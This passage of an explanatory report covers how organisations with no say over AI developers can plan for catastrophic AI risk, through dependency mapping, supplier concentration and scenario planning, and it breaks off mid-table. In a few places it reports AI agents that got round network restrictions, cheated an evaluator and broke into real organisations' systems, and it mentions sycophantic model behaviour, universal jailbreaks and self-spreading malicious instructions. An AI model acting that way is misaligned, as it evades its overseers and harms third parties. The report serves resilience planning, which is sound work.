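# What organisations with no influence over AI developers can do about catastrophic AI risk

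## What an organisation can and cannot change about AI risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A handful of developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, decide how to train these models, which safeguards to add and when to release them. A few large governments can constrain those decisions, but hardly anyone else can. An exposed organisation is a firm or institution that frontier AI could harm but that has no say in how developers build or release it. Regional hospitals, pension funds, universities, restaurant suppliers and the governments of small countries are all exposed organisations, and all of them would suffer if a model caused a catastrophe.

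Organisations already prepare for other dangers they cannot prevent, such as earthquakes, coups and banking crises. They use scenario planning to work through several imagined futures, and stress tests to check whether an institution would survive a specified shock. Country-risk practice deals with foreign governments that may default, seize assets or collapse. Insurance moves some of the cost to an insurer, and business continuity planning keeps essential services running through a disruption. Whether any of these practices would help against AI depends on what harm an AI catastrophe could do and who would survive it.

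### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The usual way to take a risk apart comes from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. In UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), an entry in its official terminology, risk is the potential loss over a period of time, as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. The hazard is the harmful event itself. Exposure is what an organisation has in its path. Vulnerability is how badly the event damages those things when it hits. Capacity, the ability to respond and recover, works by limiting the damage, so one can fold it into vulnerability and write a simple version as a product:

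loss = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

If hazard is the chance that the event happens this year, exposure is the value in its path, and vulnerability is the share of that value lost, multiplying the three gives the average loss to expect for the year.

Suppose a food wholesaler's customers order through an AI service. The hazard is the chance that the service fails, the exposure is the orders that pass through it, and the vulnerability is the share of those orders the company loses when it fails. If the wholesaler moves half the orders to another channel, its expected loss halves. If it also trains staff to recover by telephone half of the orders that would still be lost, the expected loss falls to a quarter of the original. These measures don't make the service less likely to fail, but they cut the expected loss by three-quarters whether it fails once a year or once every fifty years.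 This is useful because nobody can say how often frontier AI will cause a disaster.

The three terms in the formula are not fully independent. Attackers look for easy targets, so a badly defended company faces more attacks and more damaging ones. A company also creates a hazard of its own if it lets its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) move money or delete files. But these hazards are on the scale of one firm. Nothing the wholesaler does affects the chance that someone else's model helps a terrorist make a pathogen.

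Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of AI's risks is largely up to its builders and the societies that govern them. He thinks the right choices can make those risks very small, though never zero. UNDRR uses the term "residual risk" for the risk that remains after good prevention, for which somebody must maintain emergency response and recovery. For the wholesaler, the whole AI hazard is residual, including the part that AI developers could have removed by making better choices.

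*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to AI at the level of countries. It proposes indicators for a society's vulnerability, its capacity to cope with a shock and its capacity to adapt over the longer term, and tests them on Australia with public data. The test could not establish whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined "enough", but it did identify things to fix, such as stockpiles for health emergencies and cybersecurity practice in government. An exposed organisation can likewise expect the exercise to show what it should fix, but not whether it is resilient enough.

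The disaster scheme's concept of exposure fits AI poorly. PreventionWeb (2015) describes exposure as the location of people, buildings and infrastructure in hazard-prone areas, but AI risk has no equivalent of a flood plain. An organisation is exposed through its software, suppliers, lenders and customers, and identifying that exposure takes a separate search.

### What the catastrophe might be

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a synthesis of scientific evidence for policymakers, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. For planning, it helps to split malfunctions into accidents and loss of control. Catastrophic AI risk then covers large-scale misuse, where people use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon; accidents, where a widely used system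 fails without anyone intending it; loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system; and economic shock, where AI disrupts jobs or investment fast enough to cause a crisis. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to count an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things like democratic institutions. The probability of such a catastrophe is sharply disputed.

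The view that the danger is real enough to plan for is no longer eccentric. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the episode and reports that Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found four cases in which its models had broken into the live systems of real organisations. The damage was slight, but the victims had no part in the tests and were exposed organisations in the exact sense.

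In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, the Bank of England wrote that recent incidents had illustrated "the challenges in aligning and controlling both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics", and that growing AI capabilities were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It will also include frontier AI threats in its 2027 test of whether financial firms can keep services running, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Four days after the Bank's report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,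 calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay.

### Six routes by which harm arrives

An exposed organisation meets a catastrophe at second or third hand, so the cause matters less to it than the way the harm gets in. There are six main routes:

- Failure of AI services: a model, or the computing service behind it, stops or starts giving wrong answers, and the work that depends on it stops too.
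- AI-assisted attack: criminals, hostile states or an AI agent nobody is steering break into the organisation's systems or a supplier's.
- Falling markets and credit: share prices drop and banks lend less, and the organisation's investments, pension scheme or overdraft shrink with them.
- Loss of customers or work: AI takes over what the organisation sells, or its customers lose their own incomes and stop buying.
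- Breakdown of infrastructure or public health: electricity, payments or water fail, or a disease spreads, and neither staff nor goods can move.
- Emergency government action: a government orders AI systems off, closes a border or takes over supplies at a few hours' notice.

Of the ways AI could harm an organisation, only the failure of AI services requires the organisation or its suppliers to use AI. The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted rated sectors that use little AI, such as food services and agriculture, at two to three on a five-point vulnerability scale, lower than finance or national security. These ratings are reasonable for direct dependence on AI, but they are little help in judging indirect harm, such as a bank cutting a wholesaler's credit line.

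Harm can also reach an organisation by several routes at once. The Bank of England describes the financing of AI investment as increasingly "complex, circular and opaque", and warns that this makes stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another. Firms also rely on the same technologies and providers. A serious attack through a shared AI provider could therefore cause an ordering failure at the wholesaler on Monday and a credit problem by Friday.

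### Four sizes of loss

Money is the obvious measure of a disaster, but for planning a better one is who can still help afterwards.

| Size of loss | What has happened | Who can still help |
|---|---|---|
| Single-organisation | An attack or failure hits one organisation | Its insurer, bank and suppliers, and even its competitors |
| Sector-wide | One cause hits many organisations of the same kind, or every user of one AI provider | Government, and insurers and banks with enough business elsewhere; competitors have the same problem |
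| Societal-scale | Direct losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more, across sectors | Governments, under strain; many insurers and lenders cannot pay or will not |
| Unsurvivable | The organisation, or the society it serves, does not recover | Nobody |

A loss that starts as sector-wide in this table, judged by its dollar figure, can become societal-scale if insurers withdraw cover afterwards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written by a group from insurers, universities and AI companies, estimates that a catastrophe with only about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output. The paper attributes part of this multiplier to insurers suddenly withdrawing cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when construction projects froze and aircraft stayed on the ground.

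AI also makes it harder for a loss to stay at the bottom. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A fault in one of those models would therefore affect a large share of users on the same day. Losses that hit many organisations at once from one cause are called correlated losses.

### Six assumptions

Every practice for coping with disaster takes something for granted about the world after the disaster. Six such assumptions matter here, and each practice needs some of them:

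- Survival: a plan to rebuild after a warehouse fire supposes that a company still exists to do the rebuilding.
- An unharmed helper: an insurance claim is worth something only if the insurer can still pay it.
- A loss that can be sized: a bank cannot decide how much capital to hold against a shock without a figure for the shock.
- A known frequency: an insurer prices flood cover from records of how often the river has flooded.
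- Usable warning: advice to leave a country helps only while planes are still flying.
- Somewhere unaffected to turn: a wholesaler that loses one supplier needs another whose lorries are still running.

These six are the test for every practice, from scenario planning to business continuity. A practice that needs only the organisation's survival and a second supplier can work even if experts never agree on a probability. One that needs a known frequency will struggle from the start with frontier AI. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can finish alone doubles roughly every four months, so models built on past losses are always out of date.

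A warning can exist without anyone being able to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. If the people running the agents needed two months, a hospital in another country should not count on advance warning.

### Do these organisations really have no influence?

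Exposed organisations have a little leverage over developers through the AI products they buy, the shares they own and the trade bodies they belong to, so saying they have no influence is a simplification.

Buying AI products gives an organisation some influence over developers. Amodei argues that developers copy one another's responsible practices when job candidates say those practices decided their choice of employer, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He has an interest in thinking so, but a very large customer that refuses to sign without an outside audit surely costs a developer money. Most buyers are too small and too far removed from the developer to have this effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which several competing firms build products on one provider's language model. Competition pushes the product firms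 to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the model provider may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of the benefit. The result is theoretical and concerns harms like toxicity and misinformation more than catastrophe. Still, it fits the position of a wholesaler, whose complaints reach its software vendor rather than the developer that trained the model.

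Buyers also cannot check for themselves whether the safeguards a developer promises exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous outside audits because users, investors and insurers need a reliable way to do this. Even Anthropic's delay raised doubts. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether the company might simply have reached a natural gap between training runs, and nobody in the thread could rule it out.

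Shareholders have less power than the size of their investment suggests. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and only one of its five classes of common stock is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Seven people, including Amodei, will together hold 50.1% of the voting power through a company called Founder LLC (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). A separate trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). A pension fund could buy the stock and never win a vote that the seven opposed.

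Trade bodies have the best record of influencing how risks are managed. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity, and Trout and colleagues want the industry to do something similar for AI agents, with shared standards and incident data. Trout's co-authors include people from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the proposal already has a route to AI developers. But insurers can put pressure on companies by refusing to cover a risk, and an association of food wholesalers has no comparable leverage.

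Saeri and colleagues' expert panel, whose study the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded, tended towards the same view. The experts rated users and "affected stakeholders" as highly to extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks. For most of the risks, they gave affected stakeholders only minimal to moderate responsibility and placed most of the responsibility on developers and governments. One panellist wrote that such people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". This evidence is weaker than it looks because those categories mostly describe individuals, and because "responsibility" in the study mixed what an actor could do with what it ought to do. A low score may therefore partly reflect the panel's view of what is fair.

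Most organisations, such as hospital trusts, should not plan on changing the pace of AI development, because even the leading developers have limited control over it. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow its own work but not that of the others. Amodei, who heads a leading developer, called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project's forecasters in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, wrote that very low risk would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

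There is also an economic reason. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) observes that the benefits of making the whole AI ecosystem more robust spread across everyone while the costs fall on whoever pays, so everyone waits for someone else to act. A wholesaler that spends £10,000 on lobbying for safer AI gets only a small share of any benefit. Spending the same money on a second way to take orders protects the wholesaler even if lobbying fails.

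It makes sense for exposed organisations to ask developers for safety measures even if each has almost no influence, because if none of them asks, the little influence they have together is wasted. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safety mechanisms and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. An organisation can easily add questions to a tender document about who at the developer can stop a system and who outside checks the decision, but its plan should not depend on the answers. Organisations big enough for developers or lawmakers to notice, such as a global bank, a major reinsurer or the government of a large economy, should not assume they have no influence, because that mistake would also harm everyone else.

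## Finding out where an organisation is exposed

An organisation can find out where it is exposed by mapping its dependencies. It starts with what it does for other people and works back through everything it needs to keep doing it. Most of the work is asking suppliers and colleagues questions, and the result usually fits in a spreadsheet.

The food wholesaler is an invented company, and its figures stay the same from here on. It sells £1m of food a day to restaurants, schools and care homes. Its gross margin, which is what remains after paying for the food, is £200,000 a day. Fixed costs such as wages, rent and lorry leases are £150,000 a day, so the company makes £50,000 on an ordinary day. It has £12m in cash and undrawn credit. Customers place 60% of orders through software that relies on one AI provider, and the rest by telephone and email.

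### Services first, then suppliers

The first step is to list the services that must not stop. The list of IT systems that most companies already have isn't enough, because it puts payroll next to the software for booking meeting rooms without showing which failure would hurt a customer within days. The wholesaler's services are taking orders, keeping food cold, delivering it, paying suppliers and staff, and collecting money from customers. For each service, somebody notes who would suffer if it stopped, and how soon. A restaurant can shop at a supermarket for a day or two, but a care home with residents on special diets can't wait as long.

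The second step is to trace what each service depends on. Taking orders depends on software from a small vendor. The software passes each customer's message to an AI model, the model's developer rents computers from a cloud company, and the cloud company needs electricity and a network. The wholesaler has a contract only with the vendor. Telephone orders bypass the model, but they need a telephone line, staff who know the prices and a stock system that may well run on the same cloud.

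A chain of dependencies could go on indefinitely, so a sensible rule is to trace each one until it reaches something that several services share or that has no practical substitute. If a vendor won't answer, the dependency should be recorded as "unknown". If many of the dependencies behind the company's most important service are unknown, that is worth showing to the board.

Financial firms in the European Union have to do much of this by law. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, almost every bank, insurer and investment firm must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services. The firm uses standard templates to record the supplier, the service, the business function that depends on it, and whether that function is critical or important. For services behind critical or important functions, the firm must also list the subcontractors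 that matter and rank them by their place in the chain, with the direct supplier as 1, its subcontractor as 2 and so on. It also records how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether it has an exit plan and whether it has identified an alternative.

Supervisors collect the registers and can count how many firms depend on each supplier, because suppliers are listed under a standard company identifier. In November 2025 they used the registers to designate a first group of 19 suppliers as critical to the sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in that group, probably partly because many firms use a model through a cloud company or a software vendor. The developer is then at rank 2 or lower, where the registers have the least information.

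The wholesaler has no such duty, but it can still copy the columns. The register's main gap for this purpose is that it covers only technology contracts, so it leaves out lenders and large customers.

### Where the AI is

The third step is to mark where AI models are used. Companies that list only their own AI projects will miss most of these uses. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report for the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimated that companies buy 76% of their AI applications ready-made, up from 53% a year earlier. Some spending never passes through a purchasing department. Purchases that begin with individual users made up 27% of spending on AI applications, or closer to 40% if tools that employees buy on their own credit cards are included. AI can also arrive in an update to a product the company bought years ago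 for something else.

So the wholesaler has to ask each vendor which model the product uses, who runs it and on whose cloud, what the product does when the model is unavailable, and how much notice customers get before the model changes. It may not get good answers. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members saying that they can see little of how models are designed or when they will be updated, and that they have little control over changes vendors make, often at short notice. Those members include people from JP Morgan and HSBC, and a regional food company will probably learn less than they do.

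Finance also has the best public numbers on this kind of dependence. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, published a survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% were using AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Firms relied more on outside suppliers for the AI that mattered most to them. Suppliers provided 39% of all the AI systems that firms reported, but 53% of those that firms rated as highly material to their business, up from 35% in 2024.

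Firms also know less about the AI they buy. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, against 77% for those they built. Most (81%) relied on vendors' assurances and contract terms. Dependence on critical suppliers was a high or severe concern for 40%, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years.

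Only 105 firms completed the full survey, and the regulators warned that changes in who responded and in the survey's scope limit comparison with earlier years. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems, so a few very large users heavily influence any percentage of systems. Only about 7% of the systems were highly material. Still, these firms are closely supervised and have staff whose job is to know their suppliers, so organisations in catering supply or local government probably know less.

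### How concentrated the suppliers are

After listing its suppliers, an organisation can measure how much it depends on any one of them. The simplest measure is the largest provider's share, which is 60% for the wholesaler's orders. The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is, also takes account of the other providers. It squares each provider's percentage share and adds the results, so a single provider scores 10,000 and ten equal providers score 1,000.

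If the wholesaler counts its own telephone and email team as a provider, the index for its orders is 60² + 40², or 5,200. If it then moves half of its automated orders to software built on a second developer's model, the shares become 30, 30 and 40, and the index falls to 900 + 900 + 1,600, or 3,400. But if both developers rent their computers from the same cloud company, the shares at the cloud level are still 60 and 40, and the index there is still 5,200. The index therefore has to be worked out separately for each layer, and the layer with the highest index is the main concern.

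Shares of spending can also mislead. A supplier that takes 1% of the budget may print the labels every lorry needs before it can leave, so the wholesaler should measure how much of a service would stop without each supplier.

For the market as a whole, Trout and colleagues put the top three developers' share at more than 80%, based mainly on the Menlo report. Tully and colleagues put Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%, a total of 88%. The Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, is then between about 2,770 and 2,910, depending on how the other 12% is divided. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

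The number is less reliable than it looks. It approximates what companies spend on direct access to models, not how many deployments they have. It is a year old and rests on a survey of about 500 American decision-makers combined with Menlo's own market model. Menlo also has a financial interest in the result, because it has invested substantially in Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2025). Another venture-capital firm, a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed large companies and put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. The shares can also change quickly. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) gave the same three companies 32%, 25% and 20%, though those figures measured usage.

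The Bank's previous survey gave a lower estimate. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) reported that the top three model providers made up 44% of the model providers that UK financial firms named, while the top three cloud providers made up 73% of cloud providers. A lower figure for models is to be expected, because the survey counted the providers firms named instead of the money they spent, and large general-purpose models accounted for only 17% of the AI uses in it. DIGIT reports a 2026 figure of 79% for cloud and computing.

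These sources disagree about which developer leads and by how much, but none suggests that an organisation's vendors are spread evenly over many developers. Until a vendor says otherwise, the wholesaler should assume that any AI product it buys runs on a model from one of the three, and that its competitors' products do too.

### When a second provider helps

Whether a backup provider is worth paying for depends on how the failure happens. Trout and colleagues distinguish failures at a single point from failures with a shared trigger and failures that spread from one system to another.

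A single point of failure is something that many organisations depend on, so they are all affected when it breaks. It might be a cloud company, since three of them provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking behind AI agents. It might be an application vendor. Security researchers found a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, that could have leaked customer records from every agent on it. Or it might be the model itself. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. The update would have affected every application using that model.

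A second provider is a good defence here. Trout and colleagues write that most application developers keep a backup with a different model provider ready to take over, though they give no figure. The wholesaler would need to ask whether its own vendor does, and it should also ask about the backup's capacity. If the largest developer on Menlo's figures went down and all its customers switched at once, the remaining developers would have to carry two-thirds more traffic. A backup that worked when one vendor tested it at a quiet time might then be very slow.

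A shared trigger is an outside cause that makes separate systems fail together. Researchers have built "universal jailbreaks", inputs that get round the safeguards of many different models, and malicious instructions that copy themselves from one AI agent to the next. Attackers could use such methods against the wholesaler's main provider and its backup at the same time. So far these attacks have only been demonstrations, and Trout and colleagues think developers rebuild their systems fast enough to keep old weaknesses from piling up. A court ruling can also be a shared trigger. If an appeal court widened liability for AI, several vendors might withdraw the same feature.

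Governments can also cut off access. In 2026 many organisations lost Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after one outside decision, and later got them back. In *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, Lipczynski uses the case to argue that a policy decision abroad can have the same effect as a cyberattack. Lipczynski works for a company that sells support services, but the point holds. A British firm with a backup at OpenAI would have got through that episode, but an order covering every American developer would cut it off from all three of the largest.

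In a spreading failure, one system's behaviour sets off the next, even if no system was faulty at the start. Trout and colleagues compare it to a bank run, or to a flash crash in which trading programs sell because other programs are selling. In a small real example they give from 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then picked up those posts in later conversations, and the persona became easier to bring out.

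In the food trade, the equivalent might begin with a rumour about cooking oil. Restaurants' purchasing agents double their orders, the wholesaler's agent sees demand jump and buys more from importers, and other wholesalers' agents notice the price and do the same. Using a second AI provider would not protect the wholesaler, because that provider's agents would join in too. Members of the Bank's AI consortium similarly observed that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can cause correlated failures within and between firms even where the underlying models differ. A cap on the size of orders that go through without a person's approval would help the wholesaler. The evidence for this kind of failure is thin. No such episode has lasted long or caused a catastrophic loss, and Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people in the world study the problem full-time.

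### Money, and exposure without any AI

The fourth step is to add the financial links. Part of the wholesaler's £12m is cash, and the rest is credit that the bank has promised but not yet lent. In a crisis, the cash will still be available if the bank that holds it survives, but the credit may not be. The map should therefore record the two amounts separately, along with the date the credit agreement ends and the conditions under which the bank can cancel it sooner.

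The next place to look is the pension scheme. If it holds an ordinary global share fund, it already owns large stakes in the companies building AI. A fall in those shares could leave the scheme short of money and require the wholesaler to pay in more, quite possibly in the same quarter as its sales drop.

The wholesaler is also exposed through its customers. Each extra day they take to pay adds £1m to what they owe, and if they never paid for twelve days of sales, the loss would equal the company's whole reserve. The wholesaler should list its largest customers and ask where their money comes from. A school kitchen is publicly funded, for example, while a sandwich chain beside an office district depends on people whose jobs AI might take.

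The fifth step is to cross every AI product off the map and see what is left, because five of the six routes would still be open. The wholesaler would still need card payments, diesel, healthy drivers and electricity for its cold stores.

Put together, the wholesaler's map looks like this:

| Route | What is in its path | What the company needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of AI services | 60% of orders, with £0.12m of gross margin a day | Whether the vendor can switch to another developer, and whether the stock system shares the same cloud |
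| AI-assisted attack | Ordering, stock and payment systems, here and at the software vendor | Which suppliers can log in to its systems |
| Falling markets and credit | The undrawn credit in the £12m; the pension scheme | When and why the bank can cancel |
| Loss of customers or work | Up to the full £1m of daily sales, and unpaid invoices | Which customers depend on office workers' spending |
| Breakdown of infrastructure or public health | Cold stores, lorries, drivers, card payments | How long the generators run, and how many drivers can be ill at once |
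| Emergency government action | Imported food; restaurants that may have to close; access to the AI model | Which products cross a border, and which country's law binds the developer |

The £0.12m is 60% of the daily gross margin, assuming automated orders are as profitable as the others. It is the easiest figure in the table to work out, but not the largest exposure. A long power cut or an order to close restaurants could put the whole £0.2m daily margin at risk, and the company would have no second supplier to switch to.

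### What mapping misses

A map goes out of date quickly. A vendor can change the model behind its product without telling anyone, and the wholesaler's row for that product will then be wrong until somebody asks the vendor again. Dating every entry helps a little, because readers can see which ones to distrust.

The map also leaves out other organisations' plans. Suppose the wholesaler plans to hire generators from a local firm during a power cut. Every other cold store in the county may be planning to use the same firm, and only somebody who can see many companies' maps could spot the clash. Finance has such a body. In Britain, the Treasury has designated the local arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and Wraight reports that regulators were due to start overseeing them in July 2026. Food wholesalers have no equivalent, though their trade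 association could collect members' plans and publish the overlaps at little cost.

Mapping also does not show how likely a failure is, or how two failures would combine. The ordering failure and the cancelled credit line are in separate rows of the table, but the company might survive either one and not both.

Changes in the hazard are the hardest thing for a map to capture. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Trout and colleagues describe as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. The wholesaler's suppliers, contracts and software were the same the next day, so its map would have looked the same. But its ageing stock system would be much easier to break into once criminals had a model that good.

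## Scenario planning

The wholesaler's map shows what the company depends on today, and scenario planning is a way of thinking about how that could change. Managers describe a few different futures, called scenarios, in enough detail to imagine running the company in each, then check which of their current plans would still work. Nobody has to believe that a scenario will happen.

Scenario planning differs from forecasting. A forecaster says what is likely, and other people can check the prediction later. But a wholesaler with an accurate forecast that its AI ordering service will work on 99 days out of 100 still doesn't know what to do on the day it fails. In scenario planning, the wholesaler assumes the service has failed and works out how to respond, without estimating how likely the failure is.

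### How Shell did it

The oil company Shell developed the best-known version in the early 1970s. Pierre Wack, who led the work, described it in two articles for the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. Wack's team got little use out of its first scenarios. They combined obvious unknowns, such as high or low economic growth, into several neat futures, and managers found nothing in them that helped with a decision. The method that grew out of this has five steps:

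1. Choose the decision. A company deciding whether to build a refinery has to think decades ahead, and about different things from a company setting next month's petrol price.
2. Separate what is fixed from what is uncertain. Wack's example was the Ganges. After heavy rain at the top of the river basin, a flood downstream is already certain, although nobody there has seen it yet. In 1972 Shell's planners saw that demand for oil was rising while some producing countries already earned more than they could spend, so they had little reason to pump more. A price rise was close to certain, but its date and size were not.
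3. Build a few contrasting futures out of the uncertain things. Each has to hang together, so a future with a deep recession can't also have full restaurants. Planners often avoid having exactly three, because managers tend to treat the middle one as the forecast.
4. Test the plans against each future. Some plans work in all of them, and others pay off in only one.
5. Pick signs to watch, meaning events that would show early on which future is arriving.

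Shell's directors saw the scenarios in 1972. In the autumn of 1973 Arab producers cut supplies during a war with Israel, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Business writers often credit the scenarios with Shell's quick recovery, but much of that account comes from people who worked on them, and nobody can know how Shell would have done without them. Wack estimated that only a minority of the company's important decision-makers had acted on the scenarios before the price rose.

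### Does it help?

The better evidence comes from experiments. People who estimate an uncertain quantity, such as next year's sales, usually give too narrow a range. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Paul Schoemaker, 1993) reports that working with scenarios led business students to widen their ranges. Very extreme scenarios didn't have this effect, apparently because the students did not find them credible. *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, 2013) reports that management students who went through the whole scenario process were less swayed by how a problem was worded than students who used ordinary planning tools.

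Scenarios can also make judgement worse. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the second group's average estimate was about three times as high, because the added detail made the story more believable.

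Philip Tetlock found a similar effect for whole sets of scenarios in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After experts had worked through several possible futures for a country, the probabilities they gave added up to far more than 100%, because each future had become easier to picture and so seemed more likely.

Studies of firms provide weaker evidence. For *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance* (2018), René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum scored 83 large firms in 2008 on how well their efforts to look ahead suited their industries, then compared the firms' results in 2015. The best-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than the average and had 200% higher growth in market value. But scenarios were only one part of the score, and successful firms can more easily afford a planning department. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found mixed results in two small studies of British water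 companies and IT consultancies.

Although none of this research is about catastrophes, the experiments give a wholesaler reason to use scenarios to broaden its managers' sense of what could happen, and reason not to trust the probabilities the managers produce afterwards.

### Britain's plan for the wrong pandemic

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, traces much of what went wrong to the scenarios the government used.

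The national risk assessment had two scenarios for infectious disease. One was a flu pandemic, which in the 2019 version killed 820,000 people and made half the population ill. The other, based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, was a new non-flu disease that killed 200 people. Neither scenario covered a new non-flu disease that spread as widely as flu. Hallett, a retired judge who chairs the inquiry, concluded that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses.

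Planners assumed that nobody could stop a flu pandemic, so they prepared to cope with the sick and the dead. For the smaller outbreak, they assumed that basic contact tracing would be enough. Neither scenario required a tracing system for millions of people, so Britain didn't have one when Covid-19 arrived. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), Hallett concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

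The government dropped its 2011 pandemic strategy and improvised. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that there had been no plan to introduce a lockdown and no guidelines for when to use one. The risk assessments had also left out the damage that the government's response could do. The economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown. A company supplying restaurants could have lost most of its customers that spring even if none of its staff fell ill.

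The state's own exercises had found some of these problems. In 2003 Exercise Shipshape, which simulated SARS, drew attention to contact tracing, protective equipment and care homes. BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that training events in the 2010s simulated both flu and coronavirus outbreaks. One of them, Exercise Cygnus in 2016, found worryingly large gaps, but by June 2020 officials had completed only eight of its 22 recommendations. The inquiry also found that the government had lost knowledge of past exercises through turnover among ministers and civil servants, according to Civil Service World.

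Officials had reasons for keeping the list short. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible for the risk assessments, told the inquiry that the unit lacked the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. Experts across the Western world had also advised that flu was the greatest threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is. The missing scenario is easy to name in hindsight, but using only one scenario for each danger is close to making a forecast. Hallett wants a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, and less weight on how likely each one is.

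An organisation with a small planning team can't write a scenario for every cause, but many causes have the same consequences. Flu, a coronavirus or a pathogen designed with AI could each leave a wholesaler without half its drivers for a month. The same plan for missing drivers would be useful in all three cases.

### The AI futures already in print

The wholesaler can start from published AI scenarios. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) contains five: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. For the original set, written in 2023, the office chose five major uncertainties and gave each two extremes, which makes 32 combinations. It removed the ones that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five. The new edition treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

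*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, describes four futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of them. The credit-rating agency Moody's published three futures in September 2025 and, unlike the OECD paper, gave them probabilities. Basis Point Insight's *Moody’s Warns AI Could Redefine Sovereign and Corporate Credit by 2030* (2025) lists them as a stall after 2025 (40%), steady advance (50%) and artificial general intelligence, or AGI (10%), meaning AI at or above human level across a broad range of intellectual tasks.

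| Set | Least progress by 2030 | Most progress by 2030 | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
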